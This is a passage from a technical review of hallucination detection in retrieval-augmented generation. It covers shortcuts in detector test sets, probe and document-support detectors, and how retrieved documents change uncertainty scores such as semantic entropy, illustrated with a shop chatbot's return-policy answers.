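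The main reply is that the remedies differ. If the chatbot says "14 days" because the search found the old page, the shop should delete that page or repair the search, since a more faithful model would repeat the same wrong figure. If the current page was already in the prompt, a better search would not help, and the shop should change the prompt or the model. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) judges answers against the retrieved text so that it can attribute any error it finds to the model and not to the retriever. Liu and colleagues likewise separate remedies that change the model's input, such as better retrieval, from training that improves what it has learned about the world.

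This reply is mostly right, but a support label alone doesn't show how to fix the error. If the search returns only the page about phones and the chatbot invents a 14-day rule, the answer is unsupported, yet a better search would probably have prevented it. The shop also needs to know whether the documents contained the answer, which Joren and colleagues' sufficiency label records. They found that models often answered wrongly even with sufficient context, so better retrieval would not have fixed every error. The old policy page also counts as sufficient, because their definition allows the documents to contain a wrong answer. Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause of a substantial number of errors, even after inspecting them.

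Information about the documents can help even an operator who cares only whether answers are true. Joren and colleagues trained a simple model to predict wrong answers from the generator's stated confidence and the sufficiency label, then withheld the answers it rated most likely to be wrong. Compared with using confidence alone, adding the label raised accuracy on the remaining answers by more than 10 percentage points in the best case, which was Gemma 27B on the question set HotpotQA. The label made no difference for the same generator on another set, Musique.

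## Shortcuts in the test sets

Even when a test set defines support clearly, a detector can score well on it without comparing any answer with its documents. It can rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without being a sign of the error itself. Suppose the electronics shop tests a detector on its chatbot's short replies about returns and its long product descriptions, which contain unsupported claims far more often. A detector that only recognises product descriptions will tend to rate hallucinated outputs as more likely to be wrong than sound ones, but it can't identify which descriptions are wrong.

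### Mixed tasks

In a hypothetical set of 300 responses, 100 come from a data-to-text task, and 90 of these are hallucinated. The other 200 come from other tasks, and 80 of these are hallucinated. A simple rule scores every data-to-text response 1 and every other response 0.

There are 170 hallucinated and 130 sound responses, which make 22,100 pairs. The rule ranks the hallucinated response higher in 90 × 120 = 10,800 pairs, those that set a hallucinated data-to-text response against a sound response from another task. In 90 × 10 + 80 × 120 = 10,500 pairs, both responses come from the same side of the rule and tie. AUROC counts a tie as half:

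$$\frac{10{,}800 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10{,}500}{22{,}100} \approx 0.73$$

Within each task, including data-to-text, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The rule looks moderately good only because the test pools the tasks.

RAGTruth has a similar mix. Dubanowska and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. On this model's test responses, the rule reached an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, which scores how much an answer drew on the documents and on memory, had reached 0.733, and SAPLMA, a probe trained on internal states, had reached 0.704. The rule also works for stronger generators, scoring 0.776 on GPT-4, which hallucinated in 28% of its data-to-text responses but in under 8% of its responses for each of the other two tasks.

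Scoring each task separately removes most of the detectors' apparent skill. These are AUROCs from Dubanowska and colleagues' own runs on Llama-2-7B:

| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summarization | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Linear probe | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

SAPLMA scored 0.749 overall but did little better than guessing within any task. The linear probe, a logistic regression on the last token's vector from one layer, beat ReDeEP on all three tasks. Both probes could easily have learned to recognise the task, because data-to-text prompts contain a JSON record, which is full of braces and field names. A second linear probe, trained on the model's last layer to identify those prompts, did so perfectly.

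Some per-task results were better, such as SAPLMA's 0.891 on Mistral-7B's answers to questions. But each per-task figure is based on only about 150 test responses, and Dubanowska and colleagues found no detector that was consistently best across generators and tasks.

Pooling tasks can also inflate the score of a detector that uses no internal states. Rathmayr and colleagues ran MiniCheck, a document checker, on the responses of all six RAGTruth generators. It scored 0.663 on the pooled responses, but between 0.490 and 0.605 on the separate tasks. The problem comes from how researchers report results, not from RAGTruth itself, whose creators reported a score for each task.

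### A second dataset

A shortcut that exists only in RAGTruth should not work on other datasets. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore trained probes on either RAGTruth or SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on the other. Prompts in both datasets include a document, so this experiment does not test whether probes transfer from plain generation to RAG.

With Llama-2-7B, the linear probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.51 on SQuAD, and SAPLMA scored 0.55. A linear probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.69 there, so the internal states contained a usable signal that the probe trained on RAGTruth did not detect. The linear probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.45 on RAGTruth.

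ReDeEP's settings, which researchers tune on labelled data, also did not transfer well between datasets. On Dolly, another collection of labelled RAG answers, ReDeEP scored 0.62 for Llama-3-8B with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

The probes may have transferred somewhat better than these numbers suggest, for two reasons. First, the labels changed along with the data. People marked unsupported words in RAGTruth, while for SQuAD a larger language model judged each answer against a reference answer. A probe that had learned to predict RAGTruth's labels was therefore tested against a different definition of error.

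Second, Dubanowska and colleagues seem to have computed the AUROCs from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. One probe, trained on SQuAD, flagged every RAGTruth response, and its reported AUROC is exactly 0.5. Computing AUROC from decisions gives 0.5 whenever all of a probe's scores are above the threshold, even if the probe ranks the responses well. Some of the failures might therefore come from thresholds that did not transfer, which an operator could fix with a few labelled answers. SAPLMA's figures do not show this pattern, though, and its AUROC of 0.55 is still close to guessing.

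### The answer without its documents

A detector that judges whether documents support an answer should need those documents, so one check is to remove them. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* (2026), did this with probes trained on a model's internal states as it processes a finished answer. They compared three inputs: the answer alone, the question and answer, and the question, documents and answer together.

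They report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1.0. The baseline is a random ranking, which scores about the share of hallucinated answers in the test set.

On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, one probe reached an AUPRC of 0.97 with the full input. A probe given only the answer achieved 80.6% of that improvement over the baseline. If half the answers were hallucinated, the baseline would be 0.5 and the answer-only probe would score about 0.88 (0.5 + 0.806 × 0.47).

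The shortcut was even stronger on a test set whose hallucinated answers Gemini 2.5 Flash had written from each question, its documents and the correct answer. Detection from the answer alone worked almost as well there as detection from the full input. The answer alone was much less informative on TruthfulQA, which has no documents and uses short true and false answers written by people. A likely explanation is that a language model asked for a false answer leaves traces in its wording, although the shortness of TruthfulQA's answers may also matter. Magata and Shimomura's controls with shuffled labels and hashed answers indicate that the signal comes from the natural wording and not from a simple leak in their software.

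The 80.6% measures what the answer can supply, which may be more than the full probe took from it. For example, an invented sales figure might both sound odd and conflict with the financial report. Even if the full probe used the conflict, the comparison attributes the whole success to the answer. The remaining fifth is therefore probably closer to a minimum for what the question and documents contributed.

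### Hallucinations written to order

Many test sets contain deliberately produced hallucinations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods on six collections. They call four of these teacher-forced because the prompt already contains a correct answer and a hallucinated one. They describe the answers in the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as live-generated, meaning that a model wrote them freely and they were labeled afterwards.

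They also built a baseline that compares only the words of the hallucinated and correct answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on the medical set MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. DRIFT, their own probe, uses the differences between a model's internal states at several layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when they repeated the test with freely written answers.

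Few methods did well on live-generated answers. With Llama-3.3-70B, SAPLMA and DRIFT each scored 0.91 on HaluBench, and both averaged 0.88 across twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers for consistency, scored 0.54. Most other methods that need no labels scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

On RAGTruth, SAPLMA and DRIFT fell to 0.46 and 0.47. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but their detailed results include a score of 0.78 for a probe based on how much the internal states vary across ten sampled answers. If that score is right, hallucinations in RAGTruth are easier to detect than they suggest.

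The good results on HaluBench also call for some caution. The word-comparison baseline, which uses only surface text, scored 0.77 there, and the two probes beat it by only 0.14. In addition, the labels came from an automated judge.

Detectors that use only text also score higher when the errors were written on instruction. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports that a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned as a detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where GPT-3.5 had been told to write wrong answers. On naturally occurring errors, its F1 was 0.67 for RAGTruth's question-answering task and 0.66 for TRIVIA+, the benchmark that the paper introduces. Hallucinations make up half of HaluEval but less of the other two sets, and a smaller share tends to lower F1. However, the detector raised so few false alarms on HaluEval that a smaller share would hardly have changed its score there,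 so the natural errors must have been harder to detect.

### The question alone

Tests of plain generation have shortcuts as well. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) studies probes that predict, before Llama-3-8B writes anything, whether it will answer a factual question correctly. Such a probe could detect that the model lacks a particular fact, or it could learn only which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

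They describe three ways in which a question can give away the label:

- Some questions have several right answers but only one in the answer key. Daniel Bernoulli worked in physics, mathematics and medicine, but the key accepts only "physics", so a probe learns to expect errors on questions about people's fields of work.
- A model may be good at science and bad at history, which lets a probe predict errors from the subject alone.
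- A yes-or-no question gives even a guessing model an even chance of being right.

To measure the total effect, Seo and colleagues gave each question to sBERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters that turns text into a vector. They trained a classifier on those vectors to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. Because sBERT stores few facts and has no access to Llama's internal states, they treat the classifier's success as an estimate of what the question gives away. They call it the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE, and subtract it from the probe's score:

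$$\text{model-side signal} \approx \text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AQE}$$

On ParaRel, a set of factual questions sorted by subject, the AQE was 0.83, and on five other sets it was between 0.67 and 0.70. A probe on Llama's internal states reached 0.89 on ParaRel, so its model-side signal was only 0.06. When Seo and colleagues tested on subjects absent from the training data, the probe fell to 0.70 and the AQE to 0.58, so the model-side signal was about 0.13.

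The subtraction is rough because AUROCs are not additive. A probe also has little room to improve on a question-only score of 0.83, which might be why the model-side signal looks smaller on the original data. The fall from 0.89 to 0.70 doesn't depend on the subtraction, and it shows that much of the probe's success depended on the subjects it was trained on. If a detector's published score is lower in RAG than in plain generation, the reason may therefore be that it can no longer use a shortcut, rather than that the model-side signal is gone.

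### Results that survive some of the checks

Some detectors keep much of their accuracy when researchers control for shortcuts. Rathmayr and colleagues trained a linear probe on the states of an observer model and applied it to responses from all six RAGTruth generators. With their largest observer, the AUROC was 0.894 on pooled responses and averaged 0.859 across the three tasks, with no task below 0.838. Mixing tasks therefore accounts for only a small part of the result.

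Response length alone scored 0.664, but when they compared only responses of similar length, the probe's score fell only slightly, to 0.881. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the score by at most about 0.02, even when they also removed every evaluation prompt from that data.

These scores seem to contradict Hussain and Kantarcioglu's near-chance results on RAGTruth. A plausible reason is the amount of training data. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 and kept a fifth of them for testing. DRIFT computes 49,164 numbers for each response, far more than its number of training examples. Even with 15,090 examples, Rathmayr and colleagues had to limit their probes' complexity to keep them from memorising the training data.

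Their probe also transferred unevenly to HaluEval without retraining, scoring 0.84–0.94 on question answering, 0.68–0.80 on dialogue and 0.64–0.70 on summaries across four observers. A probe trained on RAGTruth can't have learned a shortcut that exists only in HaluEval, but the two sets may share shortcuts. Rathmayr and colleagues do not report an answer-only control, so it is unclear how much their probe depends on the documents.

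Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tests a score that depends on the documents by construction. A separate model computes the probability of each word of a finished answer twice, once with the documents in the prompt and once without them. If a sentence has $n$ tokens, and the $i$-th has probability $p_i$ with the documents and $q_i$ without them, its score is the average change in log probability:

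$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If the shop's policy page raises the probability of "30" from 0.2 to 0.9, that token adds ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5, to the gap. An invented promise of free return shipping should be about as probable with the page as without it, so its gap is near zero and the detector flags it.

Bouke took 300 hallucinated and 300 sound responses from RAGTruth and split them so that no source document appeared in both the development and test data. Across six scoring models, the gap detected unsupported sentences with an AUROC of 0.717–0.745, compared with 0.60–0.67 for perplexity and about 0.55 for sentence length. A trained classifier that combined the gap with related features, perplexity and length scored between 0.74 and 0.80 on each of the three tasks, so pooling the tasks can't explain the result. This is good evidence that the documents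 provide a signal, though a moderate one. On RAGBench, a set of short-answer questions, the gap reached only 0.60. If the scoring model already knows the 30-day rule, removing the page barely changes the probability of "30", so a supported answer looks unsupported.

*SIRIN* reports that probes on Qwen3-4B's internal states reached an AUROC of up to 0.784 on the model's own answers to SQuAD 2.0 questions. The test used a single task and no answers written specially for it, so neither mixed tasks nor such answers can explain the score. But SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and a model is probably more likely to hallucinate on those. A probe could do fairly well by recognising such questions, without checking the model's answers.

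### Controls for a sound test

Each of these shortcuts calls for a different control, and some of the controls cost almost nothing:

1. Report scores for each task and each generator. An average over tasks also works, because a rule that only recognises the task then scores 0.5.
2. Train the same kind of classifier on the answer alone and on the question alone, and report how much the full detector adds. Dubanowska and colleagues also recommend comparisons with simple rules based on features of the training set, and with plain linear probes.
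3. Keep all responses to the same document on one side of the split between training and test data. RAGTruth has six responses to every prompt, so a random split would let a detector learn that a particular document tends to cause errors.
4. Use errors that models made unprompted, and have people label them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* gives an example of what can go wrong with automatic labels. A language model prompted as a judge, with three worked examples, had an F1 of 0.93 on TRIVIA+ when the test labels came from a judge with the same prompt minus the examples, but 0.69 against human labels.
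5. Test on a second dataset without retuning, and report the ranking separately from the decisions at a fixed threshold. Otherwise a shifted threshold can look like a missing signal.
6. Keep the answer and change the document. If the chatbot's answer is "30 days", a support detector should give a higher score when the old 14-day policy page replaces the current one. The task, the question and the wording of the answer are the same in both cases, so a detector that relies only on them will not change its score.

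## Uncertainty scores once documents are in the prompt

The electronics shop's policy page can affect an uncertainty score only by changing the probabilities of the words the chatbot writes, because the score isn't computed by comparing the answer with the documents. A clear page should make the right answer much more probable, so if the chatbot still gave a wrong one, it might do so with high uncertainty, and the score would still point to errors. But the page could also make the chatbot more confident in any answer, right or wrong. Most experiments on this use two scores, predictive entropy and semantic entropy.

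### Predictive entropy and semantic entropy

Both scores start from several answers to the same prompt. Let $x$ be the prompt and $r_1,\dots,r_B$ the sampled answers. The probability of an answer, $P(r\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Predictive entropy is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

$$\text{PE}(x)=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ln P(r_b\mid x)$$

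Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers, because each sampled answer then has a low probability. Long answers also have low probabilities, because each is the product of more token probabilities, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead.

Predictive entropy treats "30 days" and "thirty days" as different answers. Semantic entropy counts them as one. If $p_c$ is the total probability of the answers with meaning $c$, then

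$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

Suppose the chatbot answers the laptop question ten times without documents. Five answers are "30 days", three are "14 days" and two are "60 days". With these shares as the probabilities, semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Predictive entropy is also 1.03 if each answer has only one wording. If the model splits the 0.5 for "30 days" equally between two wordings, predictive entropy rises to 1.38, while semantic entropy stays the same.

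Now the search returns the old policy page, which allows 14 days. The chatbot answers "14 days" nine times and "30 days" once, so semantic entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33. The score has fallen by more than two thirds, even though the most common answer has changed from right to wrong.

### How documents change the scores

Soudani and colleagues measured such changes on about 3,000 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, whose questions cover little-known people and things. They tested Llama-2-chat (2023) and Mistral v0.3 (2024), each with 7 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers per question to compute the scores, and counted the model's most likely answer as right if it exactly matched the answer key.

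The documents came from three retrievers: BM25, which matches keywords; Contriever, which compares vectors; and BM25 followed by a model that reorders its results. In two other conditions, the prompt contained either a document known to be relevant or one drawn at random from the collection. Soudani and colleagues computed seven scores: predictive entropy, semantic entropy, a version of each that gives more weight to the important words, and three scores that use only text and measure how similar the sampled answers are.

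These are their averages for semantic entropy:

| Document in the prompt | Llama-2, PopQA | Mistral, PopQA | Llama-2, TriviaQA | Mistral, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.86 | 5.66 | 4.39 | 4.29 |
| Random | 4.37 | 3.73 | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| Found by Contriever | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.85 | 3.74 |
| Known to be relevant | 3.19 | 3.26 | 3.73 | 3.67 |

The values are higher than in the laptop example because Soudani and colleagues average the negative logarithms of the groups' probabilities without weighting them. Only comparisons within the table are meaningful.

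They conclude that any document lowers uncertainty, even an irrelevant one. The PopQA results fit this conclusion. A random document lowered Mistral's uncertainty 80% as much as a relevant one did, and Llama-2's 29% as much. On TriviaQA, however, random documents raised Llama-2's semantic entropy slightly and its predictive entropy from 1.14 to 1.42.

Part of the fall may have other causes. The prompt with a document included an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens, while the plain prompt set no limit, and shorter answers tend to have higher probabilities. A model given a useless document may also say in every sample that the document doesn't contain the answer. A refusal repeated ten times has low semantic entropy, but it is not a confident error.

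Mistral's answers on PopQA look consistent with this. One of the text-only scores, which roughly counts the different meanings among the ten samples, fell from 4.18 to 1.08 when the document was random. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, observed such refusals directly in a newer model, Gemma3-27B. With a random document in the prompt, the model declined to answer about 98% of TriviaQA questions, including nearly all the ones it could answer without a document.

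### Soudani's five axioms

The table lists the five rules that Soudani and colleagues call axioms. For each rule, it shows Llama-2's average semantic entropy on PopQA before and after adding the document. Contriever retrieved the document in the first four rows, and the last row used a random document.

| Case | Uncertainty should | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| The answer stays the same and the document supports it | Fall | 3.79 → 3.16 |
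| The answer stays the same and the document contradicts it | Rise | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| The answer changes from one the document contradicts to one it supports | Fall | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| The answer changes from one the document supports to one it contradicts | Rise | 4.19 → 3.41 |
| The answer stays the same and the document is unrelated | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

They derive the two axioms about changed answers from the broader premise that a false answer should have higher uncertainty than a true one, whatever the prompts. They defend the other three as intuitive.

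Semantic entropy fell in all of the first four cases, so it violated both axioms that require a rise. The other scores did the same on PopQA. TriviaQA is a partial exception, since predictive entropy rose from 0.89 to 1.36, as the axiom requires, when a document from Contriever turned Llama-2's right answer into a wrong one.

One weakness is that Soudani and colleagues sorted the cases in the first four rows by the answer key. If the model repeated a wrong answer, they assumed that the document contradicted it. But the document may not have addressed the question, in which case there is little reason for uncertainty to rise. They therefore repeated the analysis with a classifier that judged whether the document contradicted the answer. On PopQA, semantic entropy still fell in both cases where it should have risen, from 3.70 to 3.12 and from 4.68 to 3.88.

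The last row complicates the claim about irrelevant documents. A random document lowered Llama-2's average uncertainty score over all PopQA questions but raised it on questions where the answer stayed the same. The overall fall must therefore come from questions where the answer changed, perhaps often to a refusal. At least for this model, an irrelevant document did not usually increase confidence in an answer the model would have given anyway. Mistral was less consistent: when a random document left its answer unchanged, its semantic entropy fell on Natural Questions, rose on TriviaQA and did not change significantly on PopQA.

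Evidence from newer models is also mixed. Yeh and Li tested Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-80B on 200 questions from each of four datasets. They selected questions that a model answered correctly both without documents and with relevant ones, which roughly matches the first axiom. The average log probability of the answer's tokens was significantly higher with the documents for all three models on TriviaQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. On PopQA it was significantly higher only for Llama4, and on Natural Questions it was not significantly higher for any model. So a document that confirms the answer does not always make a model more confident. Because the test covered only right answers, it can't show whether documents also raise confidence in wrong ones.

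### Thresholds and rankings

If scores fall across the board, existing thresholds stop working, but the ranking of answers doesn't necessarily get worse, as in the earlier example of threshold transfer. Each axiom compares an answer generated with a document to one generated without it. A detector in a RAG system never has to make that comparison, because every answer it scores comes from a prompt with documents.

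In the PopQA table, the two groups of wrong answers average 3.38 and 3.41 with documents, and the two groups of right answers average 3.16 and 3.01. An operator who kept a threshold of 4.0 from plain generation would miss a typical wrong answer, but wrong answers still have higher uncertainty scores than right ones on average. The largest gap between a wrong group and a right group shrinks from 1.30 without documents to 0.40 with them. Whether this lowers AUROC depends on how much the scores vary within each group, which the averages don't show.

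Soudani and colleagues report that AUROC often fell when they added retrieved documents, but generally not when they added a document known to be relevant. With documents from Contriever, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73 for Llama-2 and 0.66 to 0.79 for Mistral, which is usually worse than in plain generation but clearly better than guessing.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) gives exact figures for both settings, using two sets of questions about photographs, EVQA and InfoSeek, whose answers are in Wikipedia. One of the scores it tests is LARS, a small language model that predicts whether an answer is right from the question, the answer and the probability of each answer token. LARS's developers trained it on text questions without documents, so using it unchanged in RAG is a case of detector transfer.

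| Generator and question set | No document | Three retrievers | Document with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, EVQA | 0.745 | 0.687–0.709 | 0.674 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, InfoSeek | 0.773 | 0.752–0.762 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, EVQA | 0.709 | 0.607–0.767 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, InfoSeek | 0.751 | 0.765–0.825 | 0.772 |

Adding documents to the prompt lowered the AUROC in 11 of the 16 comparisons, by at most about 0.10. With the newer generator, Qwen3-VL-4B, documents raised the AUROC on one question set and mostly lowered it on the other. Unlike in Soudani's experiments, a document containing the answer usually lowered the AUROC. Predictive entropy, which needs no training, averaged an AUROC of 0.752 with retrieved documents.

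Binz and colleagues then trained LARS further on answers written with retrieved documents, which raised its average AUROC from 0.73 to 0.84. Much of this gain seems to depend on the question set. When they trained on one set and tested on the other, with the same generator and retriever, the retrained version beat the original in only 5 of 12 comparisons. An operator would probably need labelled answers to questions like those its customers ask.

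### Soudani's correction

Soudani and colleagues use the axioms to repair existing scores. Let $r_1$ be the answer without documents and $r_2$ the answer with them. $E$ measures from 0 to 1 whether the two answers agree, and $S(r)$ measures how well the document supports an answer. They multiply the uncertainty $U$ of the second answer by a factor that depends on all of these:

$$U_{\text{corrected}}=\bigl(k_4-k_1E-k_2S(r_1)-k_3S(r_2)\bigr)\,U$$

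They chose the constants on 300 labelled questions per set, looking for values that satisfied the axioms and also gave a high AUROC. In the most successful version, MiniCheck, a document checker, supplies $S$, and the factor is

$$1.20-0.05E-0.05\,S(r_1)-0.90\,S(r_2).$$

If the chatbot answers "30 days" both with and without the current policy page, all three quantities are close to 1 and the factor is 0.20. If it answers "14 days" both times, contradicting the page, only $E$ is close to 1 and the factor is 1.15. With the same initial uncertainty, the wrong answer's final uncertainty is therefore almost six times higher, and nearly all of the difference comes from MiniCheck's output for the final answer.

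The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy with documents from Contriever, before and after this correction.

| Generator | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.675 → 0.759 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.638 → 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.657 → 0.697 | 0.788 → 0.777 | 0.685 → 0.701 |

For Llama-2, the gains offset much or all of the drop caused by adding documents. Soudani and colleagues see this as support for the axioms because AUROC rose as more answers satisfied them, but their results include exceptions. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the correction made semantic entropy satisfy three of the first four axioms more often, yet AUROC fell. For Llama-2 on Natural Questions, AUROC rose by 0.084, but the share of repeated wrong answers whose uncertainty increased fell from 33.8% to 32.5%.

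A simpler explanation is that MiniCheck is good at finding wrong answers and the correction adds its output to the score. The choice of checker matters. When Soudani and colleagues replaced MiniCheck with a measure of how much the document changed the probabilities of the answer's tokens, semantic entropy's AUROC fell slightly for both generators on all three question sets. Their comparison does not include MiniCheck alone, so it is unclear how much the entropy contributes to the corrected score.

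The correction also assumes, as the axioms do, that the documents are trustworthy. In the example with the old policy page, the chatbot changes its answer from "30 days" to "14 days", which the page supports. The factor is 0.30, so the correction lowers the semantic entropy of this false answer from 0.33 to 0.10. If the chatbot had ignored the page and kept the true answer, the factor would have been 1.15. An operator who suspects that some documents are out of date should not use this correction to find false answers, though it may still help find unsupported ones.

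### Misleading passages

Misleading passages are common in search results. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) retrieved ten passages for each of 5,008 questions from five question sets. Two language models judged whether each passage was misleading, meaning that it was on topic but led to a false answer, and they agreed that 28.9% were. Better retrieval systems did not lower this share, which ranged from 20.3% with Contriever alone to 35.0% with a newer retriever and a strong reranker, probably because better systems find more passages that look like answers.

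Llama-3.1-8B (2024) then answered each question ten times, using a different passage each time. The entropy of the first answer token averaged 1.22 nats for misleading passages and 1.33 for all the others, so the model was slightly more confident when the passage was misleading. Many of the other passages were merely unhelpful, so these averages don't show how misleading passages compare with ones that support the right answer.

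Hsu and colleagues also tested using entropy to choose among the ten answers, keeping the one with the lowest entropy for each question. The passages these answers were based on were misleading 30.3% of the time, slightly more often than randomly chosen passages. But the answers had a much higher F1 score, which measures word overlap with the answer key, than answers based on a random passage (0.51 versus 0.33). Answers based on the top search result scored 0.48.

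These results are consistent if low entropy means the passage contains something that looks like an answer, whether or not it is true. Choosing passages by entropy would then avoid the unhelpful ones but not the misleading ones. For the laptop question, entropy could help the chatbot ignore the page about phones, but not choose between the old policy page and the current one.

To address this, Hsu and colleagues insert a short fixed text between the passage and the question. They used reinforcement learning to find wording that raises the model's entropy more on misleading passages than on supporting ones. The added text reduced the share of misleading choices to 26.0% and raised the word overlap to 0.53, a modest improvement.

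*Beyond the Context Window*, by Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026), reports more favourable results for entropy. They averaged token entropy over the first 30 tokens of 2,000 RAG answers to questions about financial filings, and reported a correlation of 0.85 with hallucination. When entropy was below 0.6, 94% of answers were grounded in fact. When it was above 1.8, 72% were hallucinated. They also sent questions to a more expensive model with the full documents whenever entropy exceeded 1.2, a threshold chosen on 500 other questions. This kept 97.4% of the expensive model's accuracy while using it for 18.2% of questions.

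The reported correlation of 0.85 calls for some caution. If each answer is classed as either hallucinated or not, hallucination rates of 6% and 72% at the two ends of the entropy range do not allow a correlation much above 0.7. The 0.85 may have been calculated from average rates for groups of answers with similar entropy, or from a graded measure of hallucination. The result also comes from a single dataset, to which Olufadewa and colleagues had added misleading passages designed to produce high entropy.

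They inspected 100 errors with high entropy and traced 67 of them to a top-ranked passage that was related to the question but factually contradictory. So a misleading passage can also come with high uncertainty. Their results may differ from Hsu's because their prompts contained several passages, and a model given both a wrong passage and a right one may be less certain of its answer. But they looked only at errors with high entropy, so they could not tell how many errors had low entropy.

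The URAG benchmark, by Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, which takes a system's errors into account. They turned eight datasets, on topics from health to programming, into multiple-choice questions. For each RAG system, they used questions with known answers to find a probability cut-off such that the options above it include the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The uncertainty score is the number of options above the cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 0.2 and the system gives "30 days" a probability of 0.5, "14 days" 0.3, "60 days" 0.15 and "7 days" 0.05, the score is 2.

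If misleading documents often make a system confident in the wrong option, the right option will often have a low probability, so the cut-off has to be lower and the sets become larger. Entropy doesn't show whether the system is confident in the right option, because it is the same whether the chatbot gives a probability of 0.9 to "30 days" or to "14 days".

Across eight RAG methods, Nguyen and colleagues found that higher accuracy usually came with smaller prediction sets. This pattern did not hold when the search returned irrelevant documents, especially if the model could not answer the question unaided. They also found that retrieving more documents could increase confident errors. Conformal prediction gives an operator a principled way to reset a threshold for RAG, but it requires labelled questions similar to the ones customers will ask. Average set size over a dataset is also little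 evidence of whether a score can identify individual wrong answers.

### Uncertainty from passages and searches

Some newer methods estimate uncertainty from the retrieved passages instead of the answer. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small model to predict how useful a passage is to a particular generator. To create the training data, they had the generator answer each question from one passage at a time. A passage's usefulness is the average of two numbers, one for whether the answer was right and one for how strongly the passage supported it. When the generator answers from five passages, the highest predicted usefulness among them is the confidence score.

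They compared this score with others on six question sets, always with five passages in the prompt. To compute one of the others, p(true), they showed the generator ten sampled answers and 20 worked examples, then asked it whether its own answer was true. The table gives the AUROC for finding wrong answers, averaged over the six sets.

| Generator (2024) | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | p(true) | Passage usefulness |
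|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Standard uncertainty scores therefore still work to some extent with documents in the prompt, though how well they work varies with the generator. On SQuAD, one of the six sets, Qiao and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.39 for perplexity with Llama-2-7B. With these newer generators and retrieved passages, perplexity scored between 0.53 and 0.74 on SQuAD.

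The scores were weakest on questions about things that do not exist. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.6 on these, while passage usefulness had at least 0.80. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suggest that a model without the relevant knowledge can confidently make up an answer and then fail to recognise that it is wrong. They also found that most probability-based scores did noticeably worse on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 than on the 2-billion-parameter version, so results from small generators may overstate how well these scores work on larger ones.

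The comparison favours passage usefulness because Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate predictor for each generator and question set, while perplexity and entropy need no labels. The predictor also never uses the answer, so if the chatbot answers "30 days" on one run and "14 days" on another from the same passages, both answers get the same score. It predicts whether the generator is likely to fail on a question, so it may rely partly on the question-side shortcuts that Seo and colleagues describe.

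Systems that search several times before answering have a further source of uncertainty, because each search depends on what the model made of the previous results. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, propose a score for such systems called R2C. Like SelfCheckGPT, it measures whether repeated answers agree, but it also disturbs the steps that lead to them. After the system has produced its answer, R2C picks a change at random and lets the system finish again from there. There are three kinds:

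- The model rewords one of its search queries, which may bring up different documents.
- The model treats what it has found so far as unhelpful and writes a new query.
- The model checks its final answer against the requirements of the question.

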